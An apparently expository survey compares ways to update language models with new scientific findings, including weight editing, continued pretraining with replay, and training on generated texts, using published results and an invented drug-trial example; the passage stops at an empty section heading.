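# Methods for updating a language model with new scientific findings: training, prompting and combinations compared

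## What a model must do when a finding is new

A large language model is a program that continues text. During training it processes a very large collection of documents and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts those documents well. When training ends, the weights stop changing. The model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can then state without supporting text in the prompt. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Research continues after that date, and several families of methods can bring a finished model up to date. Some change the weights again, some attach a separate memory, and some add the new text to the prompt each time the model answers a question.

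A language model that isn't updated can keep giving outdated medical guidance. In May 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in the UK, told doctors to calculate ten-year cardiovascular risk for people aged 25 to 84. Its earlier guideline had referred to people over 40, up to age 84. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) asked GPT-4 ten questions about when the guideline recommends calculating this risk. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had a training cutoff of April 2023, a month before the change. It kept answering 40 to 84 and got none of the ten right, but it got all ten right when connected to the guideline text. GPT-4o, which had a cutoff of October 2023, gave the new age range without access to the text.

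A later cutoff can fix the problem, but doesn't always. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the studies on one medical question and are updated as evidence comes in. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 had changed verdict. The models gave the old verdict in 32 to 41 percent of their answers to those 512 questions, although most of the newer verdicts predate the models' cutoffs. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would pick the old one a third of the time, so the models' explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge than these rates. For example, when asked whether probiotics prevent a dangerous bowel disease in very preterm infants, Mistral 24B answered yes and cited a Cochrane review from 2014. The 2023 update of that review had rated the evidence as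 low to moderate in certainty and recommended further large trials.

A model may prefer the older review because older reviews appear more often in its training text. Vladika and colleagues searched Dolma, the public training corpus of the open model OLMo 2, and found the titles of older reviews more often than those of recent ones. Old results have had longer to spread across the web. This is a correlation, and the study did not retrain a model to test it. It fits the remark by Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, that a model catches up with changed guidelines only if someone retrains it and enough of the training text reflects the change.

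### Weights, context and the place of a fact

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the next-token loss, which for a document of n tokens w₁ … wₙ is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to make the observed tokens more probable. The formula has no term for truth or date, so the model learns from a page reporting an overturned trial in the same way as from a page reporting the trial that overturned it.

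The context is the text the model can read while answering: the question, any documents supplied with it, and the answer so far. Context changes the output without changing the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. GPT-4 could therefore fail on the NICE guideline when relying on its weights alone and succeed when the guideline was in its context.

Inside the model, each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and much of the research on changing single facts concerns them. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes such a layer as

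FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming vector and K and V are weight matrices with the same number of rows. The layer first compares x with every row of K to get a score for each. The function f then suppresses the poor matches (the common ReLU version sets negative scores to zero). The layer then adds up the rows of V, each weighted by the score of the corresponding row in K. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses "keys" slightly differently, for the scores computed from the input. For most purposes, it is enough to treat the input vector as a key and the output vector as its value. Changing a stored fact then means changing which value comes out for a given key. Attention layers also have keys and values, but these are different, as *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) notes.

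*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which researchers intervened on a model's internal activity. The results suggest that attention carries information about the subject to the right position, and feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up the fact. This evidence concerns where trained models recall facts, and it doesn't establish that new facts must be added in the same place.

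Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, P with 4,096 rows and r columns and Q with r rows and 4,096 columns. The model computes with W + PQ, up to a fixed scaling factor. At rank r = 64, P and Q contain about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3 percent as many as W. Adding PQ to W after training keeps the updated model the same size as the original. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025), a benchmark for updating models with research papers, trains its models this way at rank 64, with LoRA matrices in the attention layers only. If feed-forward layers are the main store of facts, this placement may affect the results.

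### Triples and claims

We use one invented example throughout. Suppose a small trial published in 2019 found drug B better than drug A for disease D, and a model learned this in training. In 2026, a large trial finds drug A better than drug B.

Researchers who edit model weights would usually write this finding as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines an edit as (s, r, o → o*), where a new object replaces the old one and the subject and relation stay the same. The edit here would be (disease D, best treated with, drug B → drug A). This form suits facts with one right answer at a time, such as who holds an office, but it has no slot for the trial's size, the patients enrolled, the outcome measured or the year.

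*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of this. Its benchmark holds 6,196 treatment comparisons from cancer trials. Each records two treatments, a relation (superior, inferior or no difference), a condition, a clinical context, an endpoint such as disease-free survival, and a publication date. *SCIENCEMETER* uses scientific claims instead of slots. Each claim is a short sentence stating one finding about one aspect of an entity or process, which a reader can check against a single source. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it does not. Doctoral students in the respective fields judged that 90.2 percent of the claims strictly followed the rules. When the benchmark tests old or newly added papers, it gives the paper's title along with the claim, because different papers report conflicting results.

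Including a paper's title in a claim ties the finding to its source, which can remove a contradiction between findings. "Drug B is the best treatment for disease D" and "drug A is the best treatment for disease D" cannot both be true, but "the 2019 trial found B better" and "the 2026 trial found A better" can both be true, as they are in the example. The model therefore has nothing to unlearn, but it must still judge which trial should guide treatment. Testing individual claims does not measure this judgment, because a model could attribute both results correctly and still recommend drug B.

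### Novel and contradicting updates

An update is novel if the model had no earlier belief on the subject, and contradicting if it conflicts with something the model already states. The 2026 trial is a contradicting update, but it would be novel if the model had never seen a comparison of A and B. This difference matters in practice because, according to *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), models learn new associations with little harm to their other knowledge, while overwriting old ones damages even unrelated knowledge.

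Real revisions often fall between adding to earlier findings and contradicting them. In the Cochrane data, the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite conclusion, which contradicts the earlier review only mildly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,709 recommendations through successive editions of clinical guidelines and sorted the changes into 12 forms. New recommendations were the largest group, with 541. Other changes altered a dose, a threshold, the group of eligible patients or the strength of the advice, and left the rest unchanged. These partial changes can be difficult for a model to handle. When given the old recommendation and the updated evidence, the small open model Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 3.0 percent of its answers on additions, compared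 with 10.7 percent where strength or certainty had changed.

When a new scientific finding contradicts an old one, a model should usually learn the new finding without deleting the old one. The 2019 trial still took place, and its result is still part of the evidence. A reader who comes across older papers recommending drug B needs to know why they did so, and anyone pooling the evidence needs both trials. The new result may also be overturned later. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that take a different approach, sorting world knowledge into facts to retain, outdated facts to remove and new facts to acquire.

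The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline advised considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn, but kept the treatment history, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). A well-updated model would likewise keep the old result for drug B, with its date and source, but stop giving it as current advice. *RAG or Learning* (2026) observes, however, that existing weight-editing methods concentrate on overwriting a model's current knowledge and do not represent several past states of that knowledge.

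### Testing an update

The table applies the usual tests to the invented example. For the reasoning test, suppose also that drug A is a tablet and drug B an infusion.

| Test | Question | Answer after a successful update |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | For disease D, is drug A superior, inferior or no different to drug B? | Superior |
| Paraphrase | Which works better against disease D, drug A or drug B? | Drug A |
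| Reversed question | For disease D, is drug B superior, inferior or no different to drug A? | Inferior |
| Use in reasoning | Does the better drug for disease D require an infusion? | No |
| Locality | Which drug works better for disease E? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Retention | The first question again, after many later updates | Superior |

Papers use different names for these tests. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call direct recall "accuracy" and the paraphrase test "generality", and they group reversal and reasoning together as "portability". Thede and colleagues add a harder test of use, in which the model recommends a treatment without being prompted to compare the two drugs. All of these are worth scoring separately, because most of the methods they tried raised recall and paraphrase scores, but none meaningfully improved reasoning or recommendations.

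In MedKIT, 43 percent of the comparisons are labeled "no difference", and that answer stays the same when the question is reversed by swapping the two drugs. A model that ignored the order of the drugs would still be right on those comparisons.

Locality is the degree to which an update leaves unrelated answers unchanged. It is measured as the share of out-of-scope questions x for which the edited model f* gives the same answer as the original model f, so that f*(x) = f(x). Repeating an old error therefore scores as well as repeating a correct answer. Results also depend on the questions chosen. Questions about capital cities would be an easy test for the drug example. MedKIT draws its locality questions from the same group of cancers as the update, but with a different condition and clinical context, where interference is more likely. No test in the table, including locality, includes a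 question about what the 2019 trial found, and the standard definitions do not specify whether such a question counts as unrelated to the edit.

For collections of papers, *SCIENCEMETER* uses a second set of measures that takes confidence into account. It classes a model's knowledge of a claim as correct (right and confident), incorrect (wrong and confident) or unknown (not confident, whatever the answer). In the main task, three checks vote on confidence: whether the model says it needs more information, whether it answers three rewordings consistently, and whether GPT-4o judges its wording to be confident. The measures then follow claims from before the update to after it:

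- Preservation is the share of previously correct claims from older papers that stay correct.
- Acquisition is the share of previously unknown claims from the new papers that become correct.
- Projection is the share of previously unknown claims from still later papers, which the update did not include, that become correct.

An update can fail on a claim through distortion, which leaves the model confidently wrong, or through loss, which leaves it unsure. If a model had 100 older claims correct and an update leaves 80 correct, 5 confidently wrong and 15 unsure, then preservation is 80 percent, distortion 5 and loss 15. The benchmark divides acquisition in the same way. For projection it reports only loss, because a prediction that looks wrong today may prove right later. Distortion is the worse error because it gives no warning, whereas a doctor who gets a hedged answer can look the matter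 up. On the benchmark's computer science papers, the best scores any method reached averaged 85.9 percent for preservation, 71.7 for acquisition and 37.7 for projection, and no single method led on all three.

Acquisition counts only claims on which the model was unsure beforehand. If a model had confidently rejected the 2026 finding about drugs A and B because of the 2019 trial, the score would exclude that claim. Acquisition therefore mainly measures novel updates, and a high figure is weak evidence that a method can handle a reversal.

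### Where the fact ends up

The methods are easiest to keep apart by the place where the new finding comes to rest.

Some methods update all of a model's weights. Continued pretraining runs more next-token training on new text. Fine-tuning trains on a chosen set of texts or question-answer pairs, and synthetic document fine-tuning uses many machine-written documents that all treat one claim as true. The developer chooses the text, and the training procedure determines where in the network the finding is stored. LoRA belongs in this group even though it trains few parameters, because the model uses them in every answer.

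Weight editing computes a change to a few chosen weight matrices, usually in feed-forward layers, so that the key for "disease D, best treatment" produces the value for "drug A".

**An attached memory** holds the update in a separate component and leaves the original weights unchanged. SERAC, an early system of this type, stores edits in a cache, and a classifier checks whether any of them applies to a question. If one does, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers.

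A model can get a new finding from its prompt. Either someone pastes in the report of the 2026 trial, or a retrieval system searches a collection of papers and places the best matches before the question.

In the comparison by Wang, Stoll and colleagues, continued training can handle large amounts of text but is resource-intensive and hard to control. Editing is precise and needs few resources but does not suit large bodies of text. Retrieval is also precise and needs few resources, handles large collections, and is the only one of the three that they mark as usable without access to the weights. However, some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models as a service, and Zeng and colleagues cite a benchmark that tested whether such services can teach a model updated medical guidelines. Some methods, such as distillation, can move a finding from the prompt into the weights. In distillation,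 a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher, which can be the same model with the trial report in its prompt.

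## Continued pretraining on recent text

Continued pretraining is the simplest way to put new findings into a model's weights. A developer only has to collect text published after the model's cutoff and resume training on it with the same next-token loss. Nobody has to write questions or triples, or decide which facts in the text matter.

### What one training step changes

Suppose the abstract of the 2026 trial contains the sentence "Patients with disease D lived longer on drug A than on drug B." To predict each token, the model first computes a score zᵥ for every token v in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities pᵥ. If the text continues with token y, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

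∂loss/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − 1 if v = y, and pᵥ otherwise

Gradient descent reduces the loss by raising the score of the token that appeared and lowering the score of each other token in proportion to that token's predicted probability.

After "lived longer on drug", a model that learned the 2019 result might give "B" a probability of 0.7, "A" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1 together. The slopes are then −0.8 for "A" and +0.7 for "B". If a step changed the scores directly by a tenth of these amounts, "A" would rise to 0.22 and "B" would fall to 0.67. "A" would overtake "B" after ten such steps. Real training changes the weights behind the scores, so the sizes differ, but training on the abstract once typically leaves "B" more probable than "A". Most other tokens in the abstract, such as those in "95% confidence interval", contain no information about which drug won, yet each counts as much in the loss as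 "A" does.

The step also raises the probability of "A" after one particular sequence of words. The improvement may not carry over to a later question that is worded differently, such as "Which drug works best for disease D?" Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, measured this by training small models on biographies of invented people. With one biography per person, Pythia-160M predicted the first token of the answer 96 percent of the time in the wording it had trained on, but only 15 percent of the time in new wordings. With five differently worded biographies per person, it reached 95 percent in both trained and new wordings.

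Repeating a text teaches a model to recite it more readily than to answer questions about it. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) found that most models needed only three exposures to complete a passage almost perfectly from a part of it. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B made only modest gains on questions about 117 recent news articles after two training passes over them. Adding reworded versions of the articles helped much more, which is the idea behind training on generated text.

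The model also gradually loses what it gains as training continues on other text. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) tracked facts inserted into the training of OLMo-1B. In the middle and late stages of training, the retained gain fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of later text, so the loss was fastest at first. But a model may still retain part of a fact it can no longer use. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts taught by repeating one statement kept about 69 percent of their gain in log-probability even after the model no longer answered questions about them correctly and mostly gave the newest fact instead.

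### Six models trained on newer web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, tested the method on six open models: OLMo2 (1B and 7B parameters), Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama-3.1 (8B) and Gemma-3 (1B). The cutoff is August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the others. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each model trained only on crawls made after its cutoff, up to June 2025. A strict quality threshold left 6 billion tokens of text, and a looser one left 40 billion.

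The test questions came from Daily Oracle, a benchmark of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news. About 25,000 questions concern events before the December 2023 cutoff and 9,700 concern events after it. The main measure is Macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It averages separate scores for each possible answer, so a model that always answers "true" does badly. Each score combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with the share of questions with that answer that it gets right.

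Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 for questions after the cutoff and 0.027 for questions before it, but the gains varied widely between models. These figures use the best learning rate tried for each model, so they may be slightly optimistic.

| Model | Original training tokens per parameter | Macro-F1 change after cutoff | Macro-F1 change before cutoff | After-cutoff true/false questions: wrong to right | Right to wrong |
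|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 25.3% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 16.0% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 10.7% | 11.8% |

When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the changes for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B are close to noise. The researchers suggest that a model already trained on a lot of text for its size has less capacity to learn from more. Apart from Llama-3.1-8B, the after-cutoff gains fall as tokens per parameter rise, but with only six models the correlation is not statistically significant, and the model families also differ in other ways.

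A more controlled experiment supports the idea, though its models had only 6 million parameters. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish while penalizing changes to their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One that had seen 17,000 per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other.

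General abilities barely changed in the six larger models. Each model's average score across thirteen standard tasks, including science questions, arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, stayed within 0.01 of its starting point. The clearest loss was on CommonsenseQA, where the two OLMo2 models' scores fell by about 0.06.

### Gains and losses behind the average

Averages can hide many changes in individual answers. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3 percent of the after-cutoff true/false questions and from right to wrong on 13.1 percent, for a net gain of 12.2 points. It initially answered about 54 percent correctly, so roughly a quarter of its correct answers became wrong. Some of those initial correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the model had not seen the events and guessing gets half of true/false questions right.

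Questions from before the cutoff are better evidence of forgetting, because the model's original training data could have contained the answers. OLMo2-7B still lost 9.3 percent of the true/false questions from before the cutoff, while gaining 26.0 percent. On the multiple-choice questions from the same period, where lucky guesses are rarer, Llama-3.2-3B lost 10.8 percent and gained only 8.2 percent.

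Gains and losses rose together. Across 191 measurements covering different models, learning rates, datasets and LoRA ranks, the best-fitting line was

share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

A run that corrected 20 percent of the answers would thus be expected to spoil 14.5 percent. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from facts in the training text. Only about 1 percent of the Daily Oracle questions came from articles in the 6-billion-token dataset, although other pages may have covered the same events. When Öncel and colleagues wrote new questions from articles that were in the dataset, the gains were about the same size. Five of the six models also improved on questions they wrote from pages published after the last crawl, and the average change was +0.028.

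They take this as evidence that the models did more than memorize pages. But it also means that a model could improve without training on text about the event. It may have learned useful background, such as who holds which office, or become better at this type of question. Someone updating a model with the 2026 drug trial needs it to learn that particular result, and these scores are weak evidence that it would.

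### Data, learning rate and LoRA

Training on more text improved scores little. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B, the 40-billion-token dataset gave the same news scores as the 6-billion-token one, and OLMo2-1B gained only about 0.02 from the larger set. For Gemma, seven passes over the smaller dataset were no better than one, and the two models tracked during training stopped improving within the first third of the run. Öncel and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity, but they did not train on a small dataset of lower quality, so their experiment is more direct evidence that quantity matters little than that quality matters.

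The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Gemma-3-1B scored highest on news at a rate of 0.00003. Its average on the thirteen general tasks was still rising at 0.0003, but at that rate its news score had fallen slightly below the original model's. A developer may therefore have to choose between recent knowledge and general ability.

This tenfold gap may be specific to Gemma. Much of the rise in its general score came from three tasks on which it had started very low. On one of them, a set of science questions called SciQ, it went from 0.43 to 0.86. OLMo2-1B did better on both measures at a learning rate of 0.000001 than at about 0.000026. Llama-3.2-1B's overall news score fell from 0.47 to 0.42 at a rate of 0.00001, which was lower than Gemma's best rate. The learning rate needs tuning for each model, ideally on questions set aside for tuning.

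LoRA can match full training if its matrices are large enough. On after-cutoff questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.484 before training, 0.525 with LoRA at rank 128, 0.534 at rank 256 and 0.540 with full training. Gemma gave similar results, with rank 32 scoring slightly lower. LoRA saved memory but not time, because the computation still has to pass through the whole model. These runs, unlike those in *SCIENCEMETER*, placed the matrices in the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers.

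Marek and colleagues got a less favorable result for LoRA, which learned less and forgot more than full training when they trained a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text. They used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, whereas the Gemma LoRA runs used rates at least ten times higher. That could explain some of the disagreement, though the models and data also differed.

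Models usually go through further fine-tuning before release, which mostly preserved the new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-7B on example answers, with and without continued pretraining beforehand. Average accuracy on the news questions was 0.53 with it and 0.48 without. Llama-3.1-8B was also more accurate with continued pretraining, though by a smaller margin at the same learning rate. Further training on preferred and rejected answers slightly helped the updated OLMo2 model and slightly hurt the updated Llama model.

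### From web crawls to research papers

Only 30 to 40 percent of the URLs in this experiment's crawls were new to Common Crawl. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, although some of those pages had changed since, so the models were also trained again on much of what they had learned before. Öncel and colleagues think this is the main reason that before-cutoff scores improved, but they did not test it by removing the revisited pages. They also updated Llama-3.2-3B in three successive six-month rounds. Its before-cutoff score barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.535, but each round again included revisited pages.

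A stream of newly published papers would have much less of this overlap. Papers summarize earlier work in their introductions but rarely repeat the general knowledge found across the web. In the closest test, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026, *When to Review*) trained models only on sentences that had been added or changed in Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions about the older text fell from 50.2 to 43.0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and from 54.3 to 11.7 percent for TinyLlama, a 1.1B model. TinyLlama's final accuracy is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it may have lost the ability to answer in the required format as well as some of the facts.

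The slope formula suggests another problem with a narrow stream such as clinical abstracts, which lack many of the words that a general-purpose model needs. A token that never appears in the new text is never the correct next token, so every step pushes its score down a little. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) locates forgetting in the output vectors of these tokens. Its experiments, in which parts of the model were frozen during training, show that the vocabulary of the new text determines where the forgetting occurs.

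Even revisited web pages may not prevent forgetting over many years. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1B and 3B parameters on web crawls from 2013 to 2024, with 113 updates after the first crawl. Models trained only on the latest crawl at each update became clearly worse at predicting older crawls. Their performance fell much less on a test of names in Wikipedia, whether or not the passages had changed. Some of the forgetting therefore seems to concern the style and format of old web pages more than lasting facts.

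### Replaying older text

Replay means deliberately mixing older text into the new training data. If a share α of the mixture is new, training minimizes

loss = α × loss on new text + (1 − α) × loss on old text

Replay mixes earlier text into the new training data, so the model can no longer reach a low loss by fitting the new text alone. The main alternative is to penalize changes to weights that mattered for earlier text. Wang and colleagues analyzed a simplified one-layer model and found that such a penalty slows forgetting but, unlike replay, does not change the end point.

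Weight penalties helped in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but replaying old text helped more. They measured how much worse each 3B model predicted older crawls than a model trained on all the crawls together. With the larger training budget, the extra loss was 0.082 with neither method, 0.055 with a weight penalty and 0.007 when half of the text in each update was old. Models trained with half replay and a learning rate that fell from one update to the next roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation.

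Smaller shares of replay can also work. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on German text. The model's loss on general text rose by 0.419 without replay and by 0.019 with 32 percent replay, while its loss on German text was almost the same. The paper also introduces a method that chooses the share automatically. For each old text, the method measures how much the loss has risen since training began. For each new text, it measures how much higher the loss is than that of a copy trained fully on the new data. The texts with the largest differences go into the next batch. Replay starts near zero and reaches 19 to 32 percent of the batch by the end. On the German task, this method did about as well as the best fixed share, and it didn't require trying several shares first.

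Most developers of open models do not publish their training data, so the old text has to come from elsewhere. Thede, Chen and colleagues used another model's data as a substitute for Qwen's. Marek and colleagues had the model generate its own replay text, given only the marker that opens a document. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code for hardware design, replaying this text almost eliminated forgetting, provided that training penalized changes in the model's full set of next-token probabilities. Substitute data worked equally well with that penalty, but ordinary next-token training on it made forgetting worse.

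A badly designed replay scheme can do harm. Atreya and colleagues found that adding 20 percent randomly chosen old text raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on older Wikipedia questions from 43.0 to 46.2 percent. But its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell to 6.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent without replay and 77.6 percent before the update. When they instead repeated texts sooner if the model predicted them poorly and later if it predicted them well, the model scored 51.6 percent on the Wikipedia questions and 76.7 percent on GSM8K. They trained each version only once, so the collapse under random replay needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

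*PAPER2LLM++* (2026) applies replay to research papers. After each successful update, it stores training examples from that update and mixes some of them into later updates. It also holds out up to 50 examples from training and retests the model on them after later updates to detect forgetting. Replay may also make new material easier to learn. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang found that replaying general text made learning from the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient.

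Replay is riskier when the old text is out of date. Li and colleagues found that half replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, a newer library that changes faster. In the drug example, replaying old reviews that recommend drug B would push the model back toward the answer that the 2026 trial overturned. A developer would have to remove those reviews or clearly mark their dates. This problem can go undetected in retention scores. Atreya and colleagues wrote their old-knowledge questions from earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so a model could score well by keeping a fact that the update should have replaced.

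## Training on many generated texts about one finding

A trial usually has one abstract, and training on it repeatedly teaches a model the wording more readily than the finding. A developer can instead have a language model write many different texts about the finding and train on all of them.

A common but unestablished explanation for why repetition works poorly is that a model can lower its loss on a repeated sentence by learning only that sentence. After enough passes, it can predict "A" from the words "lived longer on drug" without connecting the result with disease D. If the finding appears in a hundred wordings, no single string of words comes before the answer in all of them. The texts share only the disease, the two drugs and the result, so connecting these lowers the loss on every text. This explanation fits the experiment with invented biographies, where Pythia-160M could handle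 new wordings after training on varied ones.

A generator could write these five texts about the 2026 trial:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | In a large trial reported in 2026, people with disease D survived longer if they took drug A than if they took drug B. |
| Question and answer | Which drug gave longer survival in the 2026 trial in disease D? Drug A. |
| Implication | Clinics that chose drug B because of the 2019 trial have reason to reconsider. Drug A is a tablet, so patients who switch will no longer need infusions. |
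| Case study | A woman with newly diagnosed disease D asks about treatment. Her doctor finds two trials that disagree, gives more weight to the larger one from 2026, and prescribes drug A. |
| Discussion | One reader thinks the 2019 result still settles the matter. The other points out that the 2019 trial was small and that drug B did worse than drug A in 2026. |

The discussion states the result from drug B's side, which should help with the reversed question. The implication links the result to another fact the model may have learned, that drug A is a tablet. But the implication and the case study go beyond the trial's findings, which did not include advice on what to prescribe. A generator that adds such claims can also add mistakes, and the model will learn those too.

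### Questions first or documents first

Training on question-answer pairs usually counts only part of the text in the loss:

loss = −(1/|S|) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens t in S

S contains every token of a document, but only the answer tokens of a question-answer pair. Instruction-tuning is training of this kind on many questions or requests with good answers, and developers normally do it after training on documents.

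Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried the opposite order in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024). They used Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, most of which contained facts new to Llama-2. They tested the model on questions about 256 of the articles and gave it practice questions about 1,720 others.

Standard instruction-tuning has two steps:

1. Train on all the articles, including the 256 test articles.
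2. Train on the questions and answers about the practice articles.

Pre-instruction-tuning, in its best version, has three:

1. Train on the questions and answers about the practice articles.
2. Train on those questions and answers together with the articles they come from.
3. Train on the test articles, without any questions.

| Training | Llama-2 7B, correct answers | Llama-2 70B, correct answers |
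|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Standard instruction-tuning | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and practice questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 48.1% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

After ten passes over the articles, the 7B model could predict their text almost perfectly, yet it answered only 27.6 percent of the questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that documents are harder to learn from because they combine many facts. The article on *Oppenheimer*, for example, names the film's editor in a sentence that doesn't mention the film. A model that has already practiced answering questions about films may be more likely to store the editor's name with the right title. When the 7B model went straight from the practice questions to the new articles, it scored only 28.6 percent, so the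 gain seems to depend on the second step, which pairs questions with their source.

Adding the 2026 trial this way would require questions about older trials but none about the new one. A generator can write questions about the new text if they are wanted. In *Synthetic Knowledge Ingestion*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) generated one question for each sentence of a source, each pair of neighboring sentences and each run of three, so that the same fact appears in different contexts.

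### How much variety, and how much text

To measure the effect of adding variations, Abonizio and colleagues generated 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 new versions of each of 117 news articles, trained Llama-2-7B on these and the originals, and asked it 468 questions. In one method, they requested plain paraphrases. In another, they used four prompts to request a version simple enough for a toddler, one in the style of Wikipedia, one in terse and difficult prose, and a set of questions and answers.

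Accuracy kept rising as the number of versions grew. Trained on texts from all four prompts, the model came within a few points of its score when given the right article. Most of the gain over plain paraphrasing seems to come from the question-answer texts, because the other three prompts alone did no better than paraphrasing. Abonizio and colleagues instead credit the variety of prompts. Some of the gain may be an artifact, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the training texts, though the researchers made sure no test question appeared in training. Llama-2-7B's own paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's, so a developer does not necessarily need a stronger model to write the texts.

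Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, used far more text. Their method has seven fixed prompts, which ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. Each prompt also tells the generator to stick strictly to the source. They ran the prompts over and over until the generated text was hundreds or thousands of times as long as the original in two of their three tests. The models then answered questions without the source text:

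| Test | Model | Source texts | Generated tokens | Before | After SPA | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Wikipedia passages) | Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 120 million | 31.3% | 91.3% | 90.3% |
| QuALITY (long documents) | Llama-3-8B | 265 | 455 million | 39.3% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| MultiHop-RAG (facts from several articles) | Qwen2.5-7B | 609 | 15 million | 60.9% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| MultiHop-RAG | Llama-3-8B | 609 | 15 million | 73.2% | 88.4% | 84.4% |

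The 91.3 percent on SQuAD nearly matches Qwen2.5-7B's score with the passages in its prompt. But simple rephrasing reached 86.9 percent with the same number of tokens, so most of the improvement comes from the amount of text. Adding text does not help if the texts become repetitive. Another method, SEAL, uses reinforcement learning to train its generator, rewarding texts that raise the test score of the model trained on them. SEAL did better than SPA when there was little text, but leveled off at 74.2 percent as the amount grew. Its texts had become so alike that a compression program could shrink them about 19-fold, compared with about fourfold for SPA's.

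The evidence for using seven different prompts is weaker. With 22 million tokens, models trained on text from a single prompt scored between 79.0 and 85.5 percent on SQuAD, and a model trained on text from all seven scored 87.7 percent. Training on text from only two of the prompts, implications and probing questions, gave 88.2 percent. That pair did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY, so the best choice of prompts probably depends on the questions users will ask.

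All of these tests measure whether a model can learn what a text says. None of them requires the model to give up an earlier answer, so they are better evidence about novel updates than about contradicting ones like the drug trial.

### Background stories and questions that use the fact

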